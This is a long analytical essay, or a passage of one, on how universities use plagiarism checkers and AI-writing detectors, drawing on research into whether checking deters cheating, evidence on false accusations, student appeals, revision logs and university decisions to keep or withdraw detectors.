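Court is a poor remedy for most accused students. Rignol also lost his bid for anonymity, so students who sue over a cheating accusation are likely to be named publicly. Newby waited more than fourteen months from his professor's report to the ruling, in a dispute over a workshop and a mark on his record. The OIA offers students in England and Wales a private route, but, like the courts, it cannot review academic judgement, and it usually recommends that the university reconsider the case. The outcome therefore depends almost entirely on the university's own appeal.

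LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026) concluded from Newby's case that someone with no part in the first decision should hear the appeal. At Minnesota, the graders made the accusation, a separate panel decided the case and a vice provost reviewed the decision. When Yang claimed that the graders were biased, the appeal court could therefore answer, as Brown reported, that he had shown no bias in the people who decided the case.

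At Yale, Rignol appealed against his suspension to a deputy dean, who asked the committee to meet again and decide whether he had used AI. It found that he had, citing the similarity to ChatGPT's answers, and gave him the F. The dean was right to ask, since the committee had punished him without deciding the original charge. But the committee members had already concluded that he was not being open with them. Yale could easily have convened a new panel, which would have given the second finding more authority.

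An appeal also has to address what the student says. The university that relied on a viva alone dismissed its student's appeal because "the grounds had not been met", and did not address the point about Grammarly. On appeal, the autistic student raised the planning notes and the earlier false flag, and was also rejected. After the OIA sent the case back, the student's university reconsidered the evidence and decided there had been no misconduct.

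## Effects on cheating, trust and the teaching of writing

Most students never face a hearing, but at a university that screens every submission, they all write knowing that software will check their work. Suppliers and many lecturers hope this will deter cheating. Researchers have repeatedly tested whether plagiarism checkers have this effect, but there is hardly any such research on AI detectors.

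### Whether plagiarism checkers deter copying

Robert Youmans, a psychologist at California State University, Northridge, expected that warning students about Turnitin would reduce plagiarism, and tested this on 90 final-year psychology students. According to *Does the adoption of plagiarism-detection software in higher education reduce plagiarism?* (2011), the professor told only a randomly chosen half that software would scan their term papers. The warning had no effect on plagiarism. In a second study, Youmans warned all 37 students, who wrote two papers each. Those who knew more about the software plagiarised less on the first paper but not on the second.

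Times Higher Education's *Use of Turnitin software does not deter cheating, study finds* (2012) reports that at least a tenth of the text was unoriginal in 31% of the papers in the first study and 46% in the second. Only four students clearly broke the rules, and all four had received the warning. One said he had run out of time and copied on purpose. The other three said they did not know how to use other people's work fairly.

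These results are weaker evidence against deterrence than they look. All the students had learned how Turnitin worked and signed a promise not to cheat, so the unwarned half may have expected a scan anyway. The first study was also small. If 31% of the roughly 45 unwarned students crossed the 10% line, Youmans would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if the warning brought the warned students down to about 8%.

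Other researchers found that copying fell. Bilic-Zulle and colleagues (2008) compared year groups of Croatian medical students who wrote essays from set articles. *Rational Ignorance in Education* (Dee and Jacob, 2010) reports that in that study, the share of papers with more than 10% matching text fell from 66% to 11% after teachers warned students about penalties and told them that software would check the essays. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) gives 21% and 2% for the same study, which may be the typical share of copied text in an essay. It also reports that Batane (2010) found a fall from 20.5% to 16.2% at the University of Botswana when students learned about Turnitin, with the biggest drops among the most serious cases.

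Some of these gains may not last. *Originality Detection Software In A Graduate Policy Course* (2011) reports that similarity scores in a graduate social work course fell in the short term but did not stay as low. *Gauging the effectiveness of anti-plagiarism software* (Stapleton, 2012) describes Turnitin as a useful deterrent for graduate students writing in a second language, but advises care in interpreting its results.

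Turnitin's own figure is more impressive but less informative. In an announcement carried by Faculty Focus, the company said that about 1,000 American colleges had reduced unoriginal writing by 39% over five years, based on nearly 55 million papers. Plagiarism Today's *New Turnitin Study on the Impact of Plagiarism Detection in Higher Education* explains that the company counted papers in which at least half the text matched other sources. The study had no comparison group of colleges without the software. The figure would also have improved whether students stopped copying or learned to reword the text they copied.

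### A tutorial that worked better than a threat

Dee and Jacob ran the most careful of these experiments, but they tested teaching students about plagiarism rather than checking their papers for it. In autumn 2007 they recruited 28 social science and humanities courses at a selective American college. They paired similar courses, often two taught by the same professor, and chose one from each pair at random. Students in the chosen courses had to complete an online tutorial before they could upload a paper. It had 18 screens showing correct and incorrect uses of a source, followed by a nine-question quiz with feedback on each answer. The 573 students did not know they were part of a study.

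The researchers ran about 1,250 papers through Turnitin but did not treat its scores as proof of plagiarism. Only about half of the papers scoring 15% or more contained plagiarism, and only about a third of those scoring from 11% to just under 15%. Several people therefore read the reports and decided which papers to count as plagiarised. According to J-PAL's *Student Plagiarism and Rational Ignorance in the United States*, they found plagiarism in 3.3% of the papers from courses without the tutorial and 1.3% of those from courses with it.

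If the two halves were about equal in size, those rates amount to only about 21 plagiarized papers without the tutorial and 8 with it. But the result was consistent across the 14 pairs. The course without the tutorial had more plagiarism in 11 pairs, neither course had any in two, and the tutorial course had more in only one. The benefit was greatest among students with low scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test. The tutorial cut plagiarism by about 10 percentage points among those scoring below 1,200.

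A month after term ended, the researchers asked students what they knew about plagiarism and how likely they thought professors were to catch it. Nearly everyone who had taken the tutorial answered all three factual questions correctly, compared with 87% of the others. The two groups had similar expectations of detection and punishment. The tutorial therefore seems to have worked by teaching students what plagiarism was, although only 51% of those surveyed replied.

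A different tutorial might be less effective than Dee and Jacob's. In *Online Plagiarism Training Falls Short in Biology Classrooms*, 173 ecology students each got a homework assignment, an online tutorial or no training. Those who did the homework became much better at telling plagiarism from proper use of a source. But this experiment measured whether students could recognise plagiarism, while Dee and Jacob measured whether students committed it.

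The conflicting results on deterrence make more sense given what students knew beforehand. Goddiksen, Johansen and colleagues (2024), in *The dark side of text-matching software*, point out that studies with positive results, such as Heckler and colleagues (2013), tend to come from places that had previously done little about plagiarism. Where students already learn how to avoid it, as they had at Northridge, there is little evidence that the software reduces it further. The Croatian students learned about penalties along with the software, so nobody can say how much of the fall the software caused. Comparing one year group with the next also mixes the software's effect with that of any other differences between the groups.

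Youmans suggested that the students who plagiarised either doubted that Turnitin would catch them or were desperate. But three of his four clearest offenders said they did not know the rules. Teaching those students the rules might help them, whereas the threat of being caught cannot.

### A warning about AI detection

Tabach ran the nearest equivalent experiment for AI detectors. Twenty-one people, many of them graduate students from his own network, each wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work with a chatbot open next to the page. Twelve saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, and nine did not. Tabach then measured how closely each piece matched the chatbot's replies, on a scale where 1 means a straight copy. The median was 0.953 for the warned writers and 0.978 for the others, so most people in both groups pasted AI text almost unchanged.

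The warned writers did spend longer on each piece, averaging about 11.5 minutes compared with 9.5 for the other group. Several also stopped using the chatbot, which nobody in the other group did. With so few writers, Tabach did not test whether these differences were more than chance.

He did test whether readers noticed a difference. In 1,999 comparisons, 251 judges saw one piece from each group and chose the one they thought a human had written. They chose the warned writer's piece 54% of the time. But one warned writer had ignored the chatbot completely, and judges picked that person's two pieces 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two pieces, the warned writers' share falls to about 52%. If every judgement were independent, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time in the 1,800 or so remaining comparisons. The true figure is probably higher, because judges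 saw the same 41 pieces repeatedly and their judgements were therefore not independent.

There was also no penalty for using AI in Tabach's experiment, so it is weak evidence of how students would behave if they could fail a course. He notes that students who hear about a plagiarism checker know to avoid copying without acknowledgement, while those who hear about an AI detector may not know what AI-sounding text is or how much AI help the course allows.

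Turnitin's totals do not suggest strong deterrence either. *Turnitin celebrates one year for AI writing detection* (Chechitelli, 2024) reports that the company had checked over 200 million papers for AI writing by March 2024, and classed at least 80% of the text as AI-written in about 3% of them. By 2026, Turnitin put about 15% of essays above 80%. AI use might have grown even faster without detectors, and the detector changed, so these totals show only that any deterrent effect was too weak to stop a large rise.

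A better experiment is possible, but it would be harder to run than Dee and Jacob's. They could measure plagiarism by reading matched passages, whereas researchers counting AI-written essays usually have to rely on a detector, and warned students may only have learned to avoid being flagged. A university could pair its courses as Dee and Jacob did, turn the detector on in one course of each pair, and compare students' later results on a supervised test of the same material. If students who stopped handing in AI work learned more by writing their own essays, they should do better on that test.

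### Writing for the software

Students respond to checking, though often in ways that don't improve their work. In 2020, Goddiksen and colleagues surveyed 3,424 school and university students in seven European countries. They found that 55% of undergraduates and 47% of upper secondary students had worried about being accused on the basis of an automatic plagiarism check, even though they had not plagiarised on purpose. The true shares could be lower, because in most countries only 2 to 3% of the undergraduates contacted replied, and students with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

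The researchers also interviewed 36 students. Some had avoided sources they had used before, or reworded passages that did not need it, so that the software would find fewer matches. One Danish undergraduate put 80 to 90 footnotes in a 12-page assignment while doubting that this was how one should write, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Half of all students worry about plagiarism detection software*. Many students believed that the software decided what counted as plagiarism. Mphahlele and McKenna (2019) found the same misunderstanding at South Africa's public universities, where staff treated a text-matching tool as a plagiarism detector and their reliance on it changed students' behaviour for the worse.

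In a study of 24 postgraduates at a British university, which Goddiksen and colleagues cite, students who had worried about a false accusation were no more likely than the rest to have read up on citation after the university introduced plagiarism software. More than half of all the students had done so.

By 2011 Turnitin's owner was also selling students WriteCheck, which let them scan their papers for plagiarism before submitting them to the Turnitin their colleges paid for, as Parry (2011) reported in the Chronicle of Higher Education. The company thus profited both from checking papers and from students' worry about being flagged. Checking drafts can still improve an essay, because a student who sees a highlighted sentence and its source can add the missing quotation marks or reference. An advanced composition instructor described by the University of Illinois (2021) taught her students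 to read a similarity report and gave them a "Check Yourself" link for every assignment.

Students do not get the same lesson from an AI detector, because it has no source to show them. They can only change the wording and try again.

Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old at a school in Maryland, now runs every assignment through several AI detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag. This adds about half an hour each time, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI*. A teacher had lowered her grade after a detector gave a piece she wrote about the music she listens to a 30.76% probability of AI use. Her mother said the teacher later accepted that Ostovitz had written it. Her experience may soon be common among new university students. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, found that more than 40% of teachers of 11- to 18-year-olds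 had used AI detectors in the previous school year.

Fear of being flagged can lead students to use AI. Maye (2026), in *AI Detection Pushed My Students to Use AI*, describes a student who first used it to protect her own writing, after hearing rumours that some features of her style set off detectors. One anecdote cannot show how common this is, but hers was a reasonable response to a test that students cannot inspect.

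Other students pay for reassurance that a detector won't flag their essays. Moorhouse and Jia, who teach at City University of Hong Kong, describe the market that has grown up around AI scores in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* (2026). For a few dollars, sellers on ordinary shopping sites will supply a report from the same detector the student's university uses, although its owner licenses it only to institutions. They sell single reports, bundles and monthly subscriptions, and many raise their prices when final essays are due. Some buyers have an essay checked several times, editing it until the score looks safe. Other companies sell rewriting tools, some of which defeated good detectors in the tests described earlier. Nobody has measured this market, but Moorhouse and Jia think its use is becoming common, based on the number of sellers and their conversations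 with students and colleagues.

The buyers include students who wrote their own essays and students who did not, and the sellers do not need to know which are which. Honest buyers also take on a new risk of being accused of plagiarism, because if the seller's check leaves a copy of the draft in the supplier's database, the final essay may match it. Some buyers have complained of accusations that arose this way.

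### What writing teachers object to

Teachers of writing objected to this kind of adaptation well before AI detectors existed. In *A Plagiarism Pentimento* (1993), Rebecca Moore Howard, an American scholar of composition, used the name "patchwriting" for something students often do with difficult sources, which is to copy a passage, delete some words, swap in synonyms and rearrange the grammar. Universities commonly punish this as plagiarism, but Howard regarded it as a stage in learning to write about unfamiliar ideas, and thought that a student who does it needs help understanding the source. *Internet Plagiarism and The Turn to Turnitin.com* similarly criticizes the language of "sin" in warnings to students because it does not distinguish cheats from beginners.

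Dee and Jacob's results partly support Howard. Nearly all the plagiarism they found was unattributed sentences and parts of sentences. It was most common among students with lower test scores, and a short lesson cut it by more than half. Unattributed copying differs somewhat from patchwriting, but this pattern looks more like a gap in students' training than widespread fraud.

The second objection is that universal checking presumes guilt. In *The impact of turnitin to the student-teacher relationship*, Scheg (2013) argues that Turnitin relies on a stereotype that all students would cheat if they could. She compares the software to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether a guard is watching and so behave as if one always is. Sean Zwagerman made a similar comparison in *The Scarlet P* (2008) and argued that alarm about a wave of cheating pushes teachers into policing,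 which works against education.

The main American association of college writing teachers, the Conference on College Composition and Communication, adopted much of this position in a 2013 resolution. It objected that using plagiarism checkers treats every student as a plagiarist and hands a teacher's judgement about sources to a machine. It asked universities that used them to tell students so at the start of term, offer a convenient way to opt out, and let students check their drafts. In 2023 a joint task force of the association and the Modern Language Association also urged caution with AI detectors, because of the harm a false accusation can do.

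In *A Guide for Resisting Edtech* (2017), Sean Michael Morris and Jesse Stommel objected that Turnitin makes money from students' writing while teaching instructors to distrust those students. They encouraged teachers to stop using it and to discuss the reasons with their students.

The third objection concerns what students learn from revising. Students learn much of what a writing course teaches during revision, when they usually reconsider an argument, check its evidence and make it clearer. Moorhouse and Jia report that students now describe revision mainly as a way to bring down an AI score. Their evidence comes from conversations, so it may overrepresent the most anxious students, but Ostovitz, who writes her own work, spends her half-hour the same way.

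Each objection applies more strongly to AI detectors, because an honest student who is flagged has no footnote to point to. Howard's distinction also takes a new form with chatbots. A student who asks one to smooth a clumsy paragraph may be learning to write in a second language or avoiding the work of learning, and the detector's score does not show which.

Of the three objections, presumed guilt is the weakest on its own. Universities also watch everyone in an examination hall, and few students take the invigilator's presence as an accusation. It matters more whether an honest student has anything to fear from the check. *Study examines student perspectives on AI detection tools* (University of the Philippines, 2026) notes that some students welcome AI detectors, so teachers who oppose them do not speak for every student.

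There is also some evidence that appeals to honour can reduce plagiarism. In a 1995–96 survey of 31 selective American colleges, cited by Dee and Jacob, 32% of students at colleges with an honour code admitted copying a sentence or two without attribution, compared with 43% at the other colleges. But the codes were not assigned at random, and they may make students more reluctant to admit cheating.

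### What honest students lose

Trust also suffers when students see classmates get away with cheating. Dee and Jacob borrow an argument from Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, that plagiarism is worse the more other people are harmed by relying on it. Student plagiarism is serious by that test because students partly compete for grades and recommendations, so those who cheat undetected gain at the expense of everyone else. J-PAL adds that undetected plagiarism harms every graduate by making degrees less informative to employers.

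If a course gives its top grade to the best 20 of 100 essays, and ten of those 20 are written by AI, ten students who did their own work lose a grade they had earned. This is plausible because markers in the British take-home exam experiment rarely noticed the AI answers and gave them higher marks on average.

If the university uses a detector that catches six of the ten, and staff can confirm all six cases, six honest students get their grades back. If the detector also wrongly flags 1% of the other 90 essays, about one honest student has to respond to a false suspicion. Many people would accept that exchange if the student only had to talk to the lecturer for ten minutes, but not if the student spent months under investigation.

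If the four cheats who escaped did so by paying for a rewriting tool, the detector has caught students who were careless or could not afford one, and left the advantage with those who could. Rewording also defeats plagiarism checkers, but rewording a source by hand takes the student some effort.

Lindsay Onufer, a teaching consultant at the University of Pittsburgh, told Wright that she saw a real deterrent benefit in Turnitin, especially when combined with teaching the norms of academic writing. The evidence on plagiarism fits that combination better than it fits deterrence or teaching alone. For AI detectors, the claim that honest students gain still rests on a calculation like the one above, and there are no measurements yet to use in it.

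### The strain of an investigation

Curtis and White (2026) examined how misconduct investigations affect students in *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct*. They surveyed 771 students at two Australian universities in 2024, and 22 said they had been investigated. Those 22 completed a questionnaire about their depression, anxiety and stress during the process. More than half scored in the extremely severe range for anxiety, which is the top 2% of the general population. Half reported severe symptoms of depression, and only three were in the normal range on all three measures.

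The survey covered misconduct of every kind, including ordinary plagiarism, so it cannot show whether an AI accusation is worse than any other. With only 22 students, the share with extremely severe anxiety could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters. The students were recalling how they had felt, and nobody had measured their anxiety before the allegation. Curtis and White are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause. The 22 students' scores differ so much from those of the more than 1,000 other students used for comparison that the allegations probably explain much of the difference, even if some of the 22 were already anxious.

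Some of the students had presumably broken the rules, but Curtis and White argue that extreme distress is not a proper consequence even for them. The 22 were more likely than other students to speak English as a second language.

How the university handled an investigation affected students. Some said they had learned about citation from it, while those who found it punitive felt worse. One student, whose case took about six weeks, became so anxious that they moved back home. Cases at Australian Catholic University and the University of Melbourne ran for months. Curtis and White recommend shorter investigations and easier access to counselling, and say that universities should not open a case on unreliable evidence.

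### Recording how an essay was written

Some students now protect themselves by keeping a record of their writing. An ordinary word processor with version history is enough, and the student at the University of California, Davis, was cleared by using his. Suppliers have also built tools that record how students write and show this to the instructor. Turnitin announced one in 2024 that summarises pasted text, typing patterns, total writing time and the history of drafts. Chechitelli said it would reassure students that nobody would judge their work by a score alone.

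Unlike an AI score, these records can provide evidence about the particular essay. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* recommends using keystroke logs or video recordings to help interpret a detector's result. When GPTZero scores an essay above 50%, John Grady, the Ohio teacher, checks its revision history before he speaks to anyone. If the student made few edits and spent little time on the essay, Grady asks about it.

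The harder a revision log is to fake, the better it can clear a student. Suppose a flag is right nine times in ten, and 70% of honest students but only 2% of AI users could show a log with real revision in it. Such a log divides the odds against the student by 35, which lowers the chance that the flag is right from 90% to about 20%. If AI tools that generate revision histories come into wide use and 20% of AI users can show a convincing log, the same log lowers that chance only to about 72%. The shares of honest students and AI users in this example are invented.

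A missing log is much weaker evidence. On the first set of figures, in a group of 1,000 students, 98 of the 100 AI users would have no convincing log, and neither would 270 of the 900 honest students. Anyone who treats a missing log as suspicious will therefore mostly suspect honest students.

Logging also makes the writing teachers' complaint about surveillance more serious. A plagiarism checker examines the finished essay, whereas a process log can show that the student started at two in the morning the day before the deadline, stopped for an hour in the middle of a paragraph, and deleted a personal remark. Students who know that an instructor may read all this have reason to write more cautiously, even though they need the freedom to write badly in drafts. If the supplier also uses typing patterns to judge whether a person composed the text, the university has a second detector, which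 it must test as thoroughly as the first, including on students with dyslexia and those who use dictation software.

Whether a version history protects students or surveils them depends mostly on who holds it. Students get nearly all the benefit if they keep the history themselves and share it only when their work is questioned. A university that requires logging for every essay collects records of how thousands of students work in order to settle a small number of disputes, and it must then decide who may read those records and when to delete them. Instructors can help students defend themselves by telling them in the first week of term to write in a program that saves earlier versions, and by accepting notes or a conversation from those who cannot.

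## Keeping, limiting or withdrawing the tool

A university's contract for an AI detector usually comes up for renewal after a year or two. The university can then keep the detector and have people review its flags, restrict what staff may do with its scores, or switch it off.

Nobody has a reliable count of how many universities have kept, limited or withdrawn the tool. Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, got answers from nine South African universities. Three had stopped using detection or were about to, one had never used it, and five still used it in some form with human review. In Britain, Jisc (2025) reported that the mood had "shifted decisively away" from automated detection, but a year later Aformeziem complained that universities there had not followed the withdrawals abroad. Neither gave figures. Some universities are adopting the detector, such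 as the sixteen California State campuses that gained it in 2025.

### Keeping the detector

North-West University in South Africa told Mashabane that its detector was a useful first indicator, with an accuracy above 98% and a false positive rate below 1%, the figures Turnitin gave when it launched its detector. Vanderbilt University gave the same 1% as a reason to stop using the detector, because it would have meant about 750 wrong flags on the 75,000 papers the university submitted to Turnitin in 2022. Both universities took the number from the supplier, but North-West assumed a lecturer would check each flag, while Vanderbilt had read reports of students accused without any such check.

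A licensed detector also gives instructors an approved tool to use when they suspect AI use in an essay. *Faculty*, a help page from the state university SUNY New Paltz in New York, calls Turnitin the supported tool, notes that it is built for student writing and recommends against using any other. Without a licensed tool, some instructors will probably use free detectors or chatbots despite the errors and privacy risks, though nobody seems to have measured how many do so after a university withdraws its tool.

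*Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes research by the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, and Advance HE, a body that supports university teaching. The students who took part were frustrated that their institutions did not seem able to distinguish AI-written work from the students' own.

NC State University's *Turnitin Updates* (2025) suggests running the detector on a draft. If the report shows possible AI use, the instructor invites the student to a short meeting to go through it together. A wrong flag then takes up a few minutes, and the student can still change the essay. This use of a detector is the easiest to defend, but a student who learns to lower the score on the draft will hand in a final version that the detector no longer flags.

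North-West would have a stronger case for keeping its detector if it had measured the error rate on its own students' essays and set the threshold from that. The university's figures describe the product in general, so lecturers there can't learn from them how often the detector misclassifies essays by students who write in a second or third language.

### Limiting what a score can do

The usual restriction is that a score cannot be the only evidence of misconduct. Vaal University of Technology and Nelson Mandela University told Mashabane that they follow this rule. The University of Kansas' *Why you should use caution with AI detectors* tells staff that the tool, like Turnitin's plagiarism tool, provides "information, not an indictment".

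Washington State had such a rule, and a third of its AI hearings still failed because the instructor's only evidence was a detector result. The instructor who has to follow such a rule already suspects the student, so someone else has to enforce it. At the University of South Africa, academics must review the software's output, and a college committee must validate the report before the case can go to the disciplinary office. That can stop a weak case early, provided the committee asks for evidence independent of the detector.

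A stricter rule would keep scores out of formal complaints altogether. Aformeziem asks for something close to this: universities should stop using scores as primary evidence until someone independent has validated the tools. A complete ban is easier to police than a ban on relying on the score alone, because an official only has to look for a score in the file and need not judge whether "repetitive phrasing" is separate evidence or just restates the score.

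The score may still be the reason the instructor looked more closely at the work, and the ombudsman for England and Wales thinks students should hear what prompted a suspicion. The university can tell the student about the score but leave it out of the panel's papers. The panel then has to decide, without seeing a figure like 95%, whether the other evidence is enough. The student can still raise the score if it helps the defence.

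### Withdrawing it

When Turnitin's detector went live in April 2023, Vanderbilt University (2023) told instructors to treat a flag as a reason to look further, since false positives were "an inevitability". By 16 August, after using the tool for several months and meeting with Turnitin, it had switched the detector off. Besides the 750 possible errors, the university objected that Turnitin said its model looked for patterns common in AI writing but did not define them (Vanderbilt University, 2023).

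Oregon State University disabled Turnitin's AI detector on 13 September 2023, after consulting its teaching centre and its online campus. The university found that false positives were especially common among students whose first language was not English, and that Turnitin had not properly documented its method, according to its *Turnitin AI Detection Disabled* (2023), which gives no error rates. Montclair State University in New Jersey did the same on 20 November, after a faculty advisory board recommended it. Its *Automatic Detection of AI Writing* lists Vanderbilt, Michigan State, Northwestern and the University of Texas at Austin as having made similar decisions.

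Washington State later published its own list, naming six research universities. Such lists help an administrator defend a decision, but they are weak evidence about the detector, because the universities on them were mostly judging the same product and may have relied on the same few studies and the same figure from its supplier.

The University of Waterloo in Canada ran its own tests of Turnitin's AI detector. In May 2025 it announced that it would discontinue the detector that September, after consulting associate deans, the staff who run student work placements and a committee on educational technology. The detector had labelled human writing as 100% AI-generated in more than one instance, according to the university's notice, *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin*. The notice doesn't give the number of texts tested, so the finding means little. Two such errors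 in 20 texts would be a rate of 10%, and two in 2,000 a rate of 0.1%. Waterloo also cited bias and the cost of a tool priced in US dollars.

Later withdrawals were more often part of a wider change in teaching policy. The University of Cape Town announced in July 2025 that it would drop AI scores from 1 October, after a senate committee endorsed a framework that put AI literacy and assessment design ahead of surveillance (Nozulela, 2025, *UCT drops use of AI detection software*). Curtin University in Western Australia turned the feature off on every campus from 1 January 2026. Its *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) presents the change to students as a matter of "trust and clarity" and does not mention errors. The University of the Free State, which stopped using AI detection on 1 July 2026, did cite inaccuracy, along with the harm that allegations cause.

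Washington State cancelled the tool in February 2026, in the middle of a semester. Davis, the vice provost, said that only instructors could see the AI score, so students could not explain a problem before an instructor had formed a view of it. The earlier notices had not given this reason.

The memo angered some of the instructors it was meant to help. According to WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, instructors asked why nobody had warned them or consulted the senate. When an essay scored high, some had compared it with the student's earlier work, particularly in online courses with a lot of writing. Instructors pointed out that the case for cancelling rested largely on a use of the software that the university already prohibited. They also asked for the data behind the claim of growing student distress, and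 asked what they would get instead, given that the university was buying and promoting AI products.

The objection about prohibited uses is logically sound, but the prohibition was clearly not working. The university could still have tried enforcing it more strictly before withdrawing the tool for everyone. In its reply, the senate accepted that the renewal date explained the timing, but said faculty would have benefited from more lead time. Waterloo had given its staff about four months' notice.

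### Why the plagiarism checker stayed

All these universities except Vanderbilt and Montclair have said that they still use some form of text matching, or that they were withdrawing only the AI feature. Oregon State left the rest of Turnitin unchanged. Washington State, Curtin and Free State each told staff or students that the plagiarism software would stay.

The universities rarely explain this, but the most likely reason for it is that a similarity report leads instructors to the source of the matching text, as Colorado State University noted when it objected to the AI detector in 2023. Checking sources also helps instructors get better at using the tool. The University of Waterloo's *Turnitin and iThenticate* says that reading similarity reports takes time but gets quicker with familiarity. Readers improve because they can check their first impression of each report against a source.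 Instructors seldom find out whether an AI flag was right, so they may learn very little even from reading many AI reports.

AI detection is also easier to drop than the plagiarism checker. Turnitin sells it as an extra, so a university can cancel it and keep the marking tools and the link to its course system. A university that drops the checker has to replace those.

Few universities have stopped using plagiarism software, and inaccuracy was not the main reason in the clearest cases. California Polytechnic State University cancelled its contract because too few teachers used the software, and Southampton is leaving Turnitin over the plan to train AI on students' papers. A university in Southampton's position can look for another text-matching supplier, since its complaint is about the contract.

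### Whether the reasons of 2023 still hold

Some of the published reasons are outdated. Johan Steyn, founder of the South African firm AIforBusiness, told Mashabane in June 2026 that detectors work by measuring perplexity and are therefore structurally unreliable. But GPTZero had long since dropped that method, and Turnitin's detector is a trained classifier. Goldbach, like Aformeziem, still relied that year on Liang's 2023 test of second-language essays.

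Vanderbilt's forecast that detection would "only become harder" was half right. The best detectors now catch nearly all AI text written from a plain prompt and wrongly flag very little human prose, but AI text altered with rewriting tools has evaded them almost completely. Protecting honest students is therefore a weaker reason to withdraw a detector than it was in 2023, and doubt that detectors catch careful cheats is a stronger one.

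If the actual false positive rate were 0.1%, Vanderbilt's figure of 750 falsely flagged papers would fall to 75, and at 0.01% to about eight. But Epoch AI did not test Turnitin, so a university that switched off Turnitin in 2023 can learn little from its results about how Turnitin would perform now.

Universities also differ on whether more accurate detectors would change their minds. Errors kept the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg from ever adopting one, but it told Mashabane that it would reconsider if accurate enough tools appeared. It now has reason to run a test. The University of Sydney never gave its staff a detector either, but part of its objection would apply even to a perfect one. Its students may use AI in most unsupervised work as long as they acknowledge it, so finding that AI helped write an essay would not show that anyone had broken a rule.

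The remaining objection is that nobody can inspect the evidence, and higher accuracy answers this only in part. A panel that decides on the balance of probabilities can reasonably give a lot of weight to a detector that wrongly flags one in 10,000 human essays, even if it cannot see how the detector works. Far fewer students would be falsely accused. But each of those eight Vanderbilt students would probably be worse off than the 750, because a panel that trusts the detector is less likely to believe them, and they would still have nothing in the essay to point to in their defence.

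A university could help a flagged student contest the result by running several pieces the student wrote under supervision through the same detector. If the detector flags those too, it is wrongly flagging the student's own style, and the original flag is very weak evidence. If it doesn't flag them, that is only slight evidence against the student, since timed writing is rougher. The pieces also have to be long enough for the detector to assess. This check would take little work, but it is possible only at a university that still sets supervised writing.

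### What takes the detector's place

Jisc pointed out that a university that stops using software on ordinary assignments has only human detection to rely on unless it redesigns the assessment. Most lecturers recognise AI writing little better than chance, so switching the detector off and changing nothing else protects students from one source of false accusations but leaves cheating as easy as before.

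*Artificial intelligence in higher education* (Office for Students, 2026) describes roundtables, interviews and an online survey, which together involved 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions, according to Goldbach. Participants reported that "a significant proportion" of assessments are unsupervised, and that AI can complete many of them to a high standard with little effort from the student, sometimes in minutes. They also said it was "frequently possible" to use AI in ways that nobody can reliably detect. These are the views of people who agreed to take part, so they don't establish how large the proportion is. According to McVitty's *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI* (2026), one conclusion was that relying on detection, whether to deter students or to catch them afterwards, is a "dead-end strategy".

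The regulator mostly favours supervised assessment. Fleming, its director of strategy, and Harrison-Graves write that effective assessment will often need forms that prevent AI use, such as exams, presentations, performances or practical work. Not all universities in England agree. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost called going back to paper a poor test of students' skills. An exam shows what a student can do alone in three hours, but not whether the student can find sources over six weeks and change an argument that is not working. Exams also need rooms and invigilators, which an online course may not have.

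Oral questioning can follow an essay, so the university can keep the longer piece of work. Goldbach objects that oral questioning favours students who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. His product competes with oral exams, but the objection is serious. Oral questioning also takes a lot of staff time. In a course of 300 students, marking essays at half an hour each takes 150 hours. A 15-minute conversation with each student, plus five minutes to write it up, adds 100 hours.

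Questioning a random tenth of the students would take ten hours. Someone who had AI write all 40 assessments of a degree would then have about a 98% chance of facing at least one conversation, since

$$1-0.9^{40}\approx 0.985$$

Someone who did it once would have a 10% chance. Random selection has the further advantage that an invitation accuses nobody.

Staged drafts require the instructor to do several short readings instead of one long one. They help a student who is willing to work, but, like revision histories, they are getting weaker as evidence of authorship. Vanderbilt's 2023 advice included setting essays on current issues that AI tools had not seen in training, but this was no longer much of an obstacle once chatbots could search the web.

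Charles Knight, commenting on Aformeziem's article, said that the problem was economic and that none of the proposed fixes for take-home work, "from workflows to notes to documentation", works. Aformeziem agreed that the problem was economic. Take-home essays are cheap to set for large numbers, every credible alternative takes more staff time per student, and detection software appealed to universities because it seemed to avoid that expense. The regulator is now telling vice-chancellors that they must secure their assessments, but McVitty observes that most have little money to invest in doing so.

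The University of Sydney has tried to limit the cost by securing only part of a degree. It supervises lane 1 assessments and relies on them to verify that students have learned what the programme requires. In lane 2 assessments, which are open, students may use AI if they acknowledge it, and instructors cannot restrict or ban it. Students who acknowledge no AI use are assumed to have used none, and markers grade the quality of the work without guessing how it was produced. Under the university's guidance, bland writing can lose marks if the marking criteria require something better. The University of Bath has a similar scheme, in which every assessment is either held in a closed, AI-free setting or designed on the assumption that students will use AI.

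The scheme removes most of the need to police essays, but also most of the pressure on students to write them. A student can hand in AI work all term and not find out how little they have learned until the supervised assessment. They may still pass the course. If each lane counts for half of the marks and the pass mark is 50, a student who gets 70 for an AI-written essay and 35 in the exam passes with 52.5. A university that relies on the supervised lane to assure the standard of its degrees has to require a pass in that lane by itself.

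## Applying the lessons to other software that checks on people

A university can supervise an exam to avoid doubts about who wrote the answers. A benefits agency cannot watch everyone who reports their income, so it compares records by computer and acts on the discrepancies. Its staff then have much the same problem as a lecturer with a flagged essay, because they must decide what a discrepancy proves about the person.

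The universities' record suggests five questions to ask about any system of this kind:

1. Can the person see and contest the evidence? A student can compare a matched passage with its source, but an AI score gives them nothing to compare.
2. Has anyone measured the error rate on the people the software checks? A supplier's average does not tell a university how often the tool misjudges its own second-language writers.
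3. Does the reviewer have independent evidence? An instructor who finds the prose too smooth may be reacting to the same thing that raised the score.
4. Who must prove what? At Adelphi University, an instructor's report became a finding against Orion Newby unless he contested it.
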